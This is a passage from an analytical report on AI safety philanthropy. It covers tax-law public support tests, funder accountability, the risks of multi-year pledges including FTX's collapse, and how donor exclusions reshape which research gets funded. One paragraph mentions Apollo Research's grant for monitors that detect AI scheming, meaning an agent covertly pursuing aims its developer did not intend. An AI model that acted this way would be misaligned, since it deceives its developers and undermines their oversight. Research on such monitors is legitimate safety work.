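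If the effect were equally strong in reverse, a group that gave up a $1 million grant could hope to recover about $750,000. It would have to rebuild its fundraising to do so, because donors would not replace the money on their own. An institute of ten people might have to hire a fundraiser or take its director away from research for several months a year.

The reverse effect is an assumption, since the studies did not follow charities that turned grants down on principle. Another study by Andreoni and Payne, with Sarah Smith, compared British charities that won lottery grants with unsuccessful applicants and found no sign that the grants crowded out other income. The size of the effect evidently depends on the kind of charity and grant.

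AI safety groups also raise money differently from most charities in these studies. They write a few long proposals to professional grantmakers, who can see exactly how large the budget gap is. A sympathetic grantmaker could fill it with a single grant, so the group might recover the whole sum quickly, but almost all of it would then come from one donor.

### The public support test

In the United States, giving up government money can also affect a group's legal status. The law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity. Universities and hospitals qualify because of what they do, but most independent research groups must show that they have broad support.

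Under the usual test, at least a third of a group's total support over five years must come from the public. Government grants count in full, as does most money from other publicly supported charities. Money from any other donor, whether a person, a company or a private foundation, counts only up to 2% of the total, and close relatives share one limit. The test excludes fees for services, so a contract like the one between METR and the European AI Office may not help a group pass.

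In this example, a group receives $50 million over five years. The limit for each private donor is 2% of that, or $1 million. The table shows what happens when a government grant replaces $12 million of the main donor's money.

| Source | Private money only: given | Private money only: counted | With a government grant: given | With a government grant: counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main donor | $40 million | $1 million | $28 million | $1 million |
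| Five equal donors | $8 million | $5 million | $8 million | $5 million |
| Small donors | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Government | None | None | $12 million | $12 million |
| Total | $50 million | $8 million (16%) | $50 million | $20 million (40%) |

The government grant raises the group's share from less than half of the required level to comfortably above it. A grant of about $8.7 million would have been enough. If the group later refuses public money and the main donor replaces it, the share falls back to 16%.

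A group at 16% can still qualify under an alternative test. It needs at least 10% public support and must show that it continually seeks money from the public or from government. The IRS also considers how close the group is to one third, how varied its donors are and whether its board represents the public. This involves judgement, so the group is less certain to qualify than it would be at 40%. If the main donor also replaced the five mid-sized donors, counted support would fall to $3 million, or 6%, and the group would fail this test too.

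A new charity has its first five years to build up the support the rule requires. A charity may also leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation. This is a large, unexpected gift from someone without close ties to the charity, and repeated gifts from a main backer would not normally qualify. Charities that earn fees can use a separate test, but it excludes large donors' gifts entirely, so the group in the example would do worse.

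The same donor's money can count differently toward public support depending on how it is given. Tuna and Moskovitz hold money in their private foundation and in donor-advised funds. A $12 million gift from the foundation is subject to the 2% limit. The same gift from a donor-advised fund at a public charity generally counts in full, which brings the group to 40% public support without government money. The limit can still apply if the original donor earmarked the gift for the group. In 2017 the IRS said it was considering treating gifts from donor-advised funds as the original donor's money.

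A group that fails the tests two years in a row normally becomes a private foundation. It can continue its research but faces the penalty tax on lobbying, stricter rules on dealings with insiders and a small tax on investment income. Other foundations must monitor their grants to it more closely, which may discourage some from giving.

The IRS public support test is a poor measure of independence, since a group could pass with 40% of its money from one ministry. The law counts government grants in full on the theory that elected representatives approved the spending on the public's behalf. A group that refuses government money to stay independent may therefore report a lower share of public support.

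### Who can question a funder's decisions?

Governments face more formal checks than private donors. In the United States, Congress approves an agency's budget, the Government Accountability Office examines how the agency spends it, and inspectors general look for fraud. Britain has the National Audit Office and parliamentary committees. Both countries have freedom of information laws, so a journalist could request a ministry's letters to a research group to find out whether officials had pressed the group to soften a report.

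| | Government agency | Private foundation | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its leaders | Elected politicians, directly or indirectly | Usually the donor or the existing board | Anthropic |
| What it must disclose | Spending, and many records on request | A yearly tax return listing its grants | No foundation return; Anthropic has promised to report |
| How much it must spend | Whatever the legislature directs | About 5% of its investment assets a year | No published minimum |
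| Who can investigate | Auditors, legislators and courts | The IRS and state attorneys general | Mainly Anthropic's board |

These laws have gaps. Officials can withhold information to protect national security or commercial secrets, and both grounds apply to much of what an AI testing institute does. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, one of the public bodies behind the Alignment Project, is exempt from Britain's Freedom of Information Act.

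Elections are also an imprecise way to supervise research. No one is likely to vote for a party because of how it funds alignment theory, and a minister who responds to public anger may cancel the wrong project, as the American grant terminations showed. Accountability to voters gives a government the right to set priorities, but it doesn't ensure that the research is good.

Private donors' accountability depends more on their reputation and their willingness to explain their decisions. A foundation's tax return lists the groups it funded, but not those it rejected or why. Donor-advised funds reveal even less. KSL reports that Anthropic works with Daffy, a company that offers these accounts. If an engineer gives an evaluator $500,000 through one, the public record may show the fund's name but not the engineer's.

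The groups that know a donor's decisions well are best placed to criticise it, but most of them want its money. Even a conscientious funder can miss mistakes for lack of time. Mowshowitz wrote that he worked far more hours than required for the Survival and Flourishing Fund but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely on rules of thumb. But he published his reasoning and the groups' names, so other donors can disagree with him.

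Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gilded Giving 2026* that the largest donors are "accountable to almost no one" while taxpayers bear up to 73 cents of each dollar those donors give. The 73-cent figure applies only to very rich donors with the largest tax savings. The think tank that published the report campaigns for stricter rules on philanthropy and is itself a grantee of a private foundation. The underlying point is still sound. When a billionaire deducts a gift to a safety laboratory, the public gives up tax revenue without any say in what the laboratory studies.

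### Rob Reich's case against foundations, and for them

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, developed this objection in *Just Giving* (2018), arguing that a large foundation turns private wealth into power over public life. A company that makes things nobody wants loses customers, and a politician who ignores voters can lose office, but a foundation faces neither threat. It can operate with little transparency, follow its donor's wishes long after the donor has died, and receive a tax subsidy throughout. He thinks such an institution needs a special justification in a democracy.

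Defenders of foundations reply that governments have failings too, and that having many donors protects ideas the majority dislikes. The National Science Foundation's cancellations support this view, since a researcher whose subject had become politically unwelcome could at least apply to a private donor. The defence is weaker in AI safety, where one donor, Coefficient Giving, supplies most of the private money, so a researcher it rejects has far fewer donors to turn to than defenders assume.

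Reich himself offers a better defence, which he calls discovery. Companies need a return on their investment, and politicians want results before the next election. Neither customers nor voters can punish a foundation for failing. That lack of accountability makes foundations suspect, but it also lets them support uncertain experiments for decades. If an experiment succeeds, the government can adopt it with voters' consent, and if it fails, the public has lost little.

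AI safety fits this account fairly well. Private donors were already paying for safety research in the 2000s, when few governments took the subject seriously, and Britain did not create its institute until 2023. Some ideas that seemed eccentric when donors supported them are now part of a state research programme.

One reply is that foundations seldom behave as Reich hopes. Many prefer safe projects and short grants to commitments lasting decades, and Redwood's early grant was for only 18 months. Another reply is that discovery requires someone to recognise success. A trial of a new teaching method ends with test scores, whereas a theory about controlling very advanced AI may have no decisive test until such systems exist. A donor could fund a mistaken theory for twenty years, and the researchers receiving the money would have little reason to object.

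Reich's defence does not justify secrecy either. A donor can take long-term risks and still publish its grants, its reasons and its failures. If it keeps them private, other funders may repeat its failed experiments.

A rule against government money poses a problem for this defence, because Reich expects the state to take over what works. A donor that refuses to fund any group with a government contract would have to drop a laboratory when a ministry decided to use its methods. A research group that refuses public money can still publish its results for officials to read, but it could not accept a government grant to help them apply the work.

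## Do private multi-year commitments last longer than grant cycles?

Reich's defence of foundations assumes that they are patient funders, but recent private grants in AI safety have mostly been short. Those with a published length run for 18 months to three years. Britain's budget plan for the AI Security Institute runs to 2029/30, although a general election is due by August 2029 and a new government could change the plan.

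A private donor can make a binding promise of several years' funding that no election or annual budget interrupts, which a government can rarely do. Such a promise is worth more than a series of short grants only if the donor is likely to keep it.

### Why length matters

Short-term funding hurts hiring first. Suppose a group wins a two-year grant and takes six months to recruit a researcher. If it has to start applying for renewal nine months before the money runs out, the new researcher has only nine months to produce something for the application. Someone with a secure job at an AI company may not accept those terms.

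Coefficient Giving argues that money organisations receive now is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to expand, hire and plan. This is a reason for donors to pay early as well as to promise long-term support.

Short-term funding can also make computing more expensive. Cloud companies commonly give discounts to customers who commit to one or three years of use. A group with 18 months of funding would take a risk by signing for three years, so it may pay the higher price. Long contracts have drawbacks too, because a better chip may come out a year later.

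The length of a funding commitment matters most for research that may fail. Resolution, for example, might try to prove that a promising method cannot work. Such a proof could be very valuable but take three years, and after one year the project would seem to have no results. A researcher whose funding is up for renewal then has a reason to choose a safer question.

Frequent renewals also give private donors more chances to quietly pressure grantees, as officials can when a public grant comes up for renewal.

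### Evidence from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

The best-known evidence for patient funding comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American research charity, with similar scientists who relied on NIH grants.

HHMI appointed its investigators for five years. They stayed at their universities and could change projects as they liked. The first review was fairly lenient, and investigators who lost their appointment had about two years of reduced funding to wind down. A typical NIH grant funded a particular project for about three years, and the money stopped if the scientist failed to renew the grant.

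HHMI chose scientists who were already doing well, so a simple comparison would have overstated the effect of its funding. The researchers therefore compared 73 investigators appointed in the 1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They estimated each scientist's probability of an HHMI appointment from their record, then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators. They also looked at how each group's work changed over time, so that a permanent difference in talent would not count as an effect of the funding.

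After their appointment, the HHMI investigators published about 39% more papers than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, and about 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also explored more new subjects, and published about 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before the appointment.

The flops make the result more convincing, because people who take bigger risks should have more failures as well as more successes. If HHMI had simply picked future stars, their weak papers should have become rarer. Selection could still explain part of the difference, because HHMI's reviewers may have noticed promise that publication records didn't show.

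The study cannot show how much the length of the funding mattered. HHMI investigators had about two more years of funding than NIH grantees, but they also had more freedom, a more lenient first review, funding that tapered off if they weren't renewed, and the prestige of the appointment. To isolate the effect of length, a funder would have to randomly assign scientists to three- or five-year grants that were otherwise identical.

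A donor who funds an AI safety group for five years but requires fixed milestones every six months would copy only the HHMI model's long duration. A two-year unrestricted grant from a donor who tolerates failure might encourage more ambitious work.

### From an intention to an endowment

Announcements often use "commitment" for promises of very different strength. A donor's money becomes more secure as it moves from a plan to an endowment, a fund that a charity invests to fund its work from the returns.

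| Stage | Example | What could still stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Coefficient Giving's expectation that it would commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 | A change of plan |
| Pledge | The Anthropic co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity | A change of mind or a fall in the share price |
| Signed grant | An agreement to pay a laboratory $10 million a year for three years | Unmet conditions, a breach of the terms or the donor's bankruptcy |
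| Money already paid | The first $10 million in the laboratory's bank account | Overspending or, occasionally, a legal claim for its return |
| Endowment | HHMI's investments | Bad investments or years of spending too much |

Some announcements describe funding that is firmer than an intention but weaker than a signed agreement. For example, Coefficient Giving reports that its grantmakers "recommended" the money for Redwood and Epoch AI. A recommendation normally comes before a formal gift by whoever holds the funds.

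Under American accounting rules, a nonprofit normally records an unconditional promise as income when the donor makes it, even if the money will arrive over several years, but records a conditional promise only as it meets the conditions.

An endowment offers the longest protection but requires a lot of money. A group that can safely spend 4% of its endowment each year needs $500 million to support a $20 million budget. Few AI safety donors would want to lock away that much. Resolution, for instance, believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within the next few years. If so, a donor would do better to spend the $500 million soon.

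### Resolution's $160 million

Resolution began in June 2026 under the name Sequent and announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving in July. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) put this at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it was a new nonprofit. It is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, and Resolution says it was confirmed six weeks after their first conversation.

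Neither organisation said in its announcement how many years the money should last. The $108 million base would last Resolution about three years if it spent at the rate of Redwood's grant (about $35 million a year), or nearly five at the rate of Epoch AI's (about $23 million a year). The largest grant in the field may therefore not last much longer than an ordinary three-year one.

The other $52 million, almost a third of the total, probably won't make the grant last longer, because Resolution is most likely to meet the hiring and computing conditions when it is also spending faster.

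Those conditions are sensible for a new organisation, because Coefficient Giving can use the money elsewhere if Resolution cannot find enough good researchers. But Resolution does not say who decides whether it has hired successfully. If the funder decides, Resolution will need the funder's approval before the grant ends, much as it would for a renewal.

Other researchers will also depend on this grant. The base includes a small budget that Resolution plans to pass on to alignment researchers elsewhere and to shared services it relies on. Someone who receives $100,000 this way formally has Resolution as a funder, but would lose that support if Coefficient Giving stopped paying.

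### How much security does a longer promise buy?

The value of a multi-year commitment depends on how likely a funder is to break it and how likely a funder is to decline to renew a short grant. No one has measured either risk for AI safety, so the percentages in this calculation are illustrative.

A group that relies on one-year grants must win four renewals to keep its full budget for five years. If each renewal has an 85% chance, the chance of winning all four is 0.85⁴, or 52%. With a five-year pledge, the group needs no renewals, but the donor might default. If the risk of default is 5% in each of the last four years, the chance of receiving the full amount is 0.95⁴, or 81%.

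The table adds two arrangements in which the funder pays each grant in full at the start. It assumes that nobody replaces a funder who leaves.

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance of five full years | Average years of funding |
|---|---|---|
| One-year grants, four renewals at 85% | 52% | 3.7 |
| Two-year grants paid in advance, two renewals at 85% | 72% | 4.4 |
| Three-year grant paid in advance, one renewal at 85% | 85% | 4.7 |
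| Five-year pledge, 5% risk of default in each of the last four years | 81% | 4.5 |

A three-year grant paid in advance does slightly better than the five-year pledge, because the group faces only one renewal decision and already holds the money for the first three years. But funders might be stricter after longer grants. If the chance of renewal were 70%, the group would have the same chance of five full years of funding, and the pledge would be the better offer.

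A second funder makes a group less likely to lose all its funding but more likely to lose some of it. Suppose two independent funders each pay half the budget in one-year grants, again with an 85% chance of renewal each time. Each has a 52% chance of staying for five years. The chance that at least one stays is 77%, compared with 52% for a single funder who pays for everything, but the chance that both stay is only 27%. On average, the group receives the same amount either way.

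With five equal funders, the chance that all leave falls to about 2.5%, but the chance that all stay is only 4%. A group like FAR.AI, which named five principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, should expect to lose one occasionally. It can survive the loss if no supporter pays for too much of the budget and the director has time to look for replacements.

The funders also have to be independent of one another. Suppose that, on top of the ordinary risk at each renewal, there is a 20% chance over the five years of a crash in AI shares that ends both grants. The chance of keeping at least half the budget then falls from 77% to 62%.

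### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Private funders can default on their commitments. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 with AI safety among its main causes. By September it had committed about $160 million, the same amount as Resolution's grant. On 10 November the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

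Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. A group that had read his public statements and checked published figures for his wealth could easily have concluded he was a safer donor than most governments.

Even groups that had received their money could not be sure of keeping it. American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company recover some payments made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, particularly if the company was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return, as with a gift. FTX's new managers asked recipients to return donations voluntarily and warned that they might sue those who didn't.

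Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to return about $26.8 million, the same amount it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center decided to give back a $1.25 million FTX grant. Open Philanthropy gave the centre the same amount in general support in November 2022, so that grant may have been a replacement. FTX's managers went to court to get records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million from FTX.

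A small group that had spent its grant on salaries was in the worst position, because it might have had to repay the money even though it had done the work it promised. Reserves help in such cases, but few young organisations have large ones.

Open Philanthropy invited groups stranded by FTX's collapse to apply for help. It also paused most new commitments in its work on long-term risks, including AI, while it reconsidered how much it could afford. A group with an FTX grant and an application at Open Philanthropy might have thought it had two independent funders, then found both in doubt in the same month.

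FTX's failure differed from the US government's grant cancellations in 2025. NSF ended the grants it disliked and left most of the others alone, and some researchers elsewhere recovered their money through the courts. FTX stopped paying all its grantees at once, whatever they studied, and no judge could make it keep its promises. But another private donor could offer help within weeks, while the researchers who sued waited months for a ruling.

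KSL quotes Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, as saying that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. They don't seem to have acted on that lesson in AI safety, given the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving.

### When the manager closes but the fund survives

The AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund had a milder problem when the Meridian Institute, the separate nonprofit that first ran it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, has managed the fund directly since then.

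The AI Safety Fund kept making grants. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. Replacing the administrator was enough to keep the fund going because the companies and foundations behind it were still solvent.

Applicants still waited about a year between the fund's call for proposals in late 2024 and its announcement of the recipients. The handover may have caused some of the delay, though grant programmes can be slow without one.

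The change also brought the AI companies closer to the recipients. Meridian, an outside organisation, used to run the fund, but now a body founded by those companies manages it. Researchers who had accepted money because the manager was independent of the companies might have hesitated after the change, even though the donors were the same.

Apollo Research is one of the 11 recipients. Its project is on monitors for scheming, which is when an AI agent covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The monitors have no access to the agent's internal workings. Apollo's policy, published a month before the announcement, rules out grants from organisations it evaluates. The fund is not one of them, but some of its sponsors build the kind of models Apollo evaluates. Apollo may consider a pooled fund separate enough, or may have accepted the grant before it adopted the policy.

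Many groups' policies require a check on who the funder is only when the money first arrives. A grant agreement could require the funder to tell recipients about a change of manager and let them withdraw without penalty.

### Can the Anthropic co-founders change their minds?

Press reports on Anthropic's share filing describe the co-founders' pledges as revocable, as one would expect of a general promise to give money away. If a founder announces that he will donate 80% of his shares but names no charity, no charity can claim that he owes it anything.

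A promise to a named charity is legally stronger, though how much varies by state. American courts have often asked whether the charity gave something in return or spent money because it relied on the promise. For example, a safety institute that signed a lease after a donor promised it $10 million would have a better case than one that had only issued a press release. A few courts have enforced charitable promises without evidence of either. Charities rarely sue, partly because doing so might scare off other donors.

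The founders could make their pledges firmer by giving the shares to a foundation or a donor-advised fund. They could not take the shares back, but they could still influence which charities benefited and when. This would guarantee that the money eventually went to charity, but not that any of it went to AI safety. Donor-advised funds have no legal minimum payout, so money in one could remain undistributed for years.

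The founders could keep their promise in full without giving anything to safety research. According to KSL, the US Treasury secretary said that at least one of them would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Benjamin Soskis, a historian quoted in the same report, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier generations did, because they see both danger and promise in the technology.

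The timing adds uncertainty too, because the share price could change a great deal before spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees will first be free to make large gifts. An engineer might tell an institute in November about a planned gift of shares worth $2 million, and those shares might be worth $1 million by April. If the institute's managers have already hired three people because they expected the full amount, the institute bears the whole loss. A pledge of a fixed dollar amount would leave the price risk with the donor.

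Anthropic's matching shares would lose value along with the gift. A research group should treat almost all of this wealth in its plans as only an intention to give until it has a signed agreement, and preferably until it has the money.

### The case against long commitments

A long grant can keep paying for work that is no longer useful. This risk is greater in AI than in most sciences because the field changes so quickly. Resolution justifies its plan partly by arguing that leading models can now make real progress on theoretical problems. A five-year grant for alignment theory signed in 2021 would have funded a plan written before such help existed. The researchers could have changed course under an unrestricted grant, but a detailed work plan would have committed them to the old approach.

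Long grants also keep people on the projects they fund. Coefficient Giving thinks AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. If that is correct, the field could lose more than money by paying a mediocre team's salaries for five more years, because some of those researchers would otherwise move to better projects.

Donors can reduce the problem by paying in stages and reviewing the work between payments. Resolution's conditions concern its capacity to use the money, which is fairly easy to check and does not penalize researchers for failed ideas. But a group can hire quickly and still do poor research. Donors could detect that by basing conditions on results, though this might again pressure researchers to choose projects that are likely to succeed.

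HHMI waited several years and then judged a scientist's work as a whole. An AI safety donor could do something similar by asking outside experts, after three years, whether the group it funded had learned anything important, including that its first plan was wrong. The experts would need to know the work well and not be hoping for money from the same donor, and such people are hard to find in a field this small.

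Another arrangement is a rolling grant, in which the donor adds a year at each annual review. A group might start with three years of money and, after a good first year, have three years left again. It would need two extensions to secure five years. At the illustrative rate of 85%, its chance of getting both is 72%, the same as with two-year grants. The advantage is that if the donor refuses to extend, the group still has two years to finish its work, find other money or help its staff find jobs.

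The donor still reviews a rolling grant every year and so keeps some influence. An agreement could limit that influence by listing the acceptable reasons for ending support early, such as fraud or the departure of most of the research team. Without such a list, a donor with shares in an AI company could reduce an evaluator's funding after an unwelcome report and call it a change in strategy.

How soon a donor expects advanced AI to arrive also affects the choice. If the critical period is the next two or three years, a promise of money in 2031 is worth little, and the donor should pay for more researchers and computing now. If progress takes longer, a field that has spent everything by 2029 could lose experienced people while they are still needed. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for very rapid progress and others that work across a range of timelines. A donor with a single large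 gift could also divide it, paying the first two or three years in advance and putting the rest under a signed agreement with a review before each later payment.

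## How do exclusions change which research gets supported?

When a donor excludes groups with government money or political ties, the funding goes to eligible groups instead, and some excluded groups change their plans to qualify. What happens to the remaining excluded groups' work depends on whether another funder will pay for it.

### Ten proposals and $10 million

Suppose a donor has $10 million and receives ten proposals that cost $2 million each. Its advisers rank them by merit, from 1 to 10. The groups behind proposals 1, 2 and 4 hold government contracts, and those behind proposals 3 and 6 have lobbying affiliates. Without exclusions, the donor funds proposals 1 to 5. If it excludes both kinds of group, it funds proposals 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10.

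Only the fifth-ranked proposal gets a grant both with and without the exclusions. With them, the donor funds every eligible proposal, so its advisers' ranking no longer affects which ones get grants. The tenth-ranked proposal gets $2 million even if the advisers thought it was a poor idea, unless the donor keeps the money.

To put a number on the loss, say the best proposal is worth 10 points, the next 9, and so on down to 1.

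| Donor's rule | Ranks funded | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusions | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 40 |
| No lobbying affiliates | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 | 36 |
| No government contracts | 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 26 |
| Both exclusions | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 16 |

The donor loses 4 points under one rule alone and 14 under the other. Under both rules, the donor loses 24 points rather than 18, because each extra exclusion pushes the donor further down the list, where the replacements are worse.

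The loss also depends on how much the proposals differ. The donor would lose 95% of the value if each proposal were worth half as much as the one above it, but almost nothing if all ten were nearly equal. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes a commitment to "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. A donor who takes this approach should expect to lose a lot of value under any rule that excludes the best proposals.

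In the example, most of the excluded groups rank near the top. If they had ranked 6 to 10, the rules would have done no harm. Real cases are probably closer to the example, at least for government contracts, because officials tend to hire groups that are already good at the work. METR and Epoch AI both have government clients.

Now add a second donor with no exclusions, who chooses the best proposals the first donor has left.

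| Second donor's budget | Total points if the first donor excludes no one | Total points with both exclusions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| $4 million | 49 | 35 | 14 |
| $10 million | 55 | 55 | 0 |

If the second donor has $10 million, it funds all five excluded groups, and the two donors have only swapped grantees. If it has $4 million, it can fund the groups ranked 1 and 2 but not those ranked 3, 4 and 6.

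In AI safety, the result would depend heavily on which donor adopted the rule. Coefficient Giving could easily support the groups a small donor rejected, but the other private donors would not have enough money to make up the difference if Coefficient Giving adopted the rule.

### Changing plans to qualify

Some excluded groups may change to become eligible. If the group ranked first earns $300,000 from its government contract, it would gain by giving up the contract for a chance at $2 million. The group ranked third might close its lobbying affiliate for the same reason. The donor could then fund the groups ranked 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8, worth a total of 31 points, and its loss would fall from 24 points to 9.

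The donor's grants would look almost as good as before, but a ministry would have lost its adviser and a legislature would hear less from people who understand the research. Neither loss would appear in the donor's accounts. Groups might also comply only on paper, for example by giving an affiliate a new name and a separate board while the same people keep talking to one another.

Applicants respond to incentives much smaller than exclusion. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund let groups take some of their grant as a matching pledge, which pays out only if they raise money elsewhere. Groups that accepted this risk got a boost in their evaluation, and many did, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). A rule that decides whether a group can apply at all should have a stronger effect.

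### Which research is most exposed?

No one has measured how these rules affect different kinds of safety research, but what each kind requires gives a fair idea.

| Type of research | What it needs from governments | Exposure to a rule against government money | Exposure to a rule against political groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | Little | Low | Low |
| Interpretability | Little | Low | Low |
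| Tests for biological, chemical and cyber dangers | Sometimes classified knowledge or official partners | High | Low to moderate |
| Governance research | Officials as readers, and sometimes as clients | Moderate | High |

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, need computing power and access to the model's internal workings. They can get that access from a company or by downloading an open model. Theorists need even less. Some of them use public money, such as the Alignment Project's grants, but a private donor could replace it.

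Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to separate from the state, because some of them need the classified information that private donors cannot provide.

Much of this testing does not need secrets, though. About half of the 11 projects that the AI Safety Fund announced in December 2025 concern biological or cyber risks, and companies and philanthropies paid for all of them. One is a Morgan State University study of how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. The Frontier Model Forum chose the 11 from more than 100 proposals, so private funders seem to be leaving some work of this kind unfunded.

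A rule against government money could therefore affect some research areas more than others, which a simple ranking wouldn't show. If ranks 1, 2 and 4 in the example all test models for biological dangers, the donor might replace them with three good theory projects and leave nobody testing for those dangers.

Governance researchers face a different problem, because their work is most useful when officials act on it. Open Philanthropy's favourite example is a task force on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons, which the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded in 1991 as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the resulting report, briefed senators from both parties and then stayed to help draft a bill. By 2013 the programme it created had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. A donor who refused to support anyone who helped write legislation could not have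 funded Carter.

A donor can also avoid political work without a rule against it. Open Philanthropy held back on some policy goals because it could not tell whether they would help. For instance, tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the danger or give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

It illustrated the problem by comparing two $1 million grants. One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. The other has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which lowers its expected value to 20 units.

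Other private donors are more willing to pay for policy research. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million, in collaboration with Macroscopic, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The sum is useful but small, and a single call for proposals on one theme would not replace a large donor's support for policy research as a whole.

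### What Good Ventures stopped funding

The best-documented case of donor limits in this field began in June 2024, when Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, withdrew from several areas it had funded through Open Philanthropy. The episode shows what can happen when the largest donor refuses to fund some work, although Good Ventures was not applying a rule against government or political money.

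Good Ventures said that it had expanded too fast for its leaders to keep up with every cause, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the work. It said the areas made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one programme. Forbes India reports that the couple gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. Even 5% of $600 million is $30 million, close to what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its whole 2025 round.

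Neither organisation published a list of the areas. Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, named only one in the post announcing the change, *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). It was whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, a new area his staff had hoped to explore. Commenters added wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, said his organisation had become ineligible too, although it works on AI safety.

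Without a list, small donors could not easily tell which groups needed them. One asked for it in the comments for exactly that reason.

Moskovitz spent hours answering critics there. He objected when people reduced his motives to public relations, and said he was also short of energy, attention and political influence. He and Tuna had cut funding in areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". They had first tried to judge grants individually, but he could not predict which ones he would later regret, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. He therefore chose broad exclusions, knowing he would probably give up some valuable work.

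In one of his examples, the couple funded a group in 2019 for work unrelated to Chesa Boudin, later San Francisco's district attorney. The group went on to support Boudin, and many people in the city blamed Moskovitz, who had not voted for Boudin. A public clarification helped only a little. This is a good argument for a recipient rule, because restricting the use of the grant did not protect the donor. It also suggests that such a rule would have to be broad, since the donor would have had to guess in 2019 whom the group would later support.

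Habryka thought the policy was closer to a blacklist than to a narrower set of priorities. He argued that the strange-sounding topics had attracted many of the field's best thinkers, as well as donors such as Jaan Tallinn. He wrote that AI risk was too complicated for a funder to decide in advance which conclusions researchers could reach. Moskovitz doubted that those topics had attracted the other donors. Habryka had a financial interest in the argument, but he was right that researchers who study whether an AI system has preferences may learn something useful about controlling it.

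Other critics pointed out that most of the bad press was about work that Good Ventures kept funding, and that some successful animal welfare projects had once seemed just as odd. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's account that his decisions were having a chilling effect on people around Open Philanthropy. He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it.

Defenders replied that people who believe in a project make better funders for it than people who find it a burden. One commenter reasonably expected the best of the abandoned projects to attract such donors, but Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had earlier discouraged his efforts to bring in more funders. Moskovitz apologised and took much of the responsibility for the lost time.

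Some replacement funding appeared. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a forum discussion from later that year, someone from the research group Rethink Priorities reported that The Navigation Fund would support its work on insects through 2026. The group's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. It had raised some money for research on AI sentience but had no long-term commitments. Tallinn supported Lightcone with $1.3 million in 2025, about half of it as a matching pledge.

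Good Ventures partly reversed its decision in October 2025. Berger announced it would again consider research on the moral status of AI, along with more right-of-centre AI policy and some work on the long-term future. The change came 16 months after the withdrawal, almost as long as the field's shortest published grants. A group that had lost its only funder could easily have closed by then.

By 2026, Moskovitz was apparently supporting Lightcone, his main critic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a joint grant to Lightcone in which his share appears to be just over $3 million, more than four times Tallinn's, counting Tallinn's matching pledge. He also appears to have given $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank. The list names Moskovitz rather than his foundation and gives no reason for the change. The grants show that a donor's exclusions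 can end before a small group has recovered from the damage they caused.

### Several judges for one donor's money

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund used 12 outside evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, to decide which groups deserved money. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each extra dollar would do. The first $100,000 might keep a team together, for instance, while the next $100,000 might pay for a better office. Tallinn draws similar curves showing how much money he would trust each recommender to allocate. Software then simulates many ways to divide the total, and he can adjust the result.

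Six recommenders judged applications in general, three looked especially for projects that protect freedom, and three looked especially for projects that promote fairness. All of them could recommend any eligible group, but the totals they recommended differed greatly.

| Group | General panel | Freedom panel | Fairness panel | Simulated average of all recommenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
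| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| RAND's technology and security centre | $274,000 | $749,000 | $0 | $0 |
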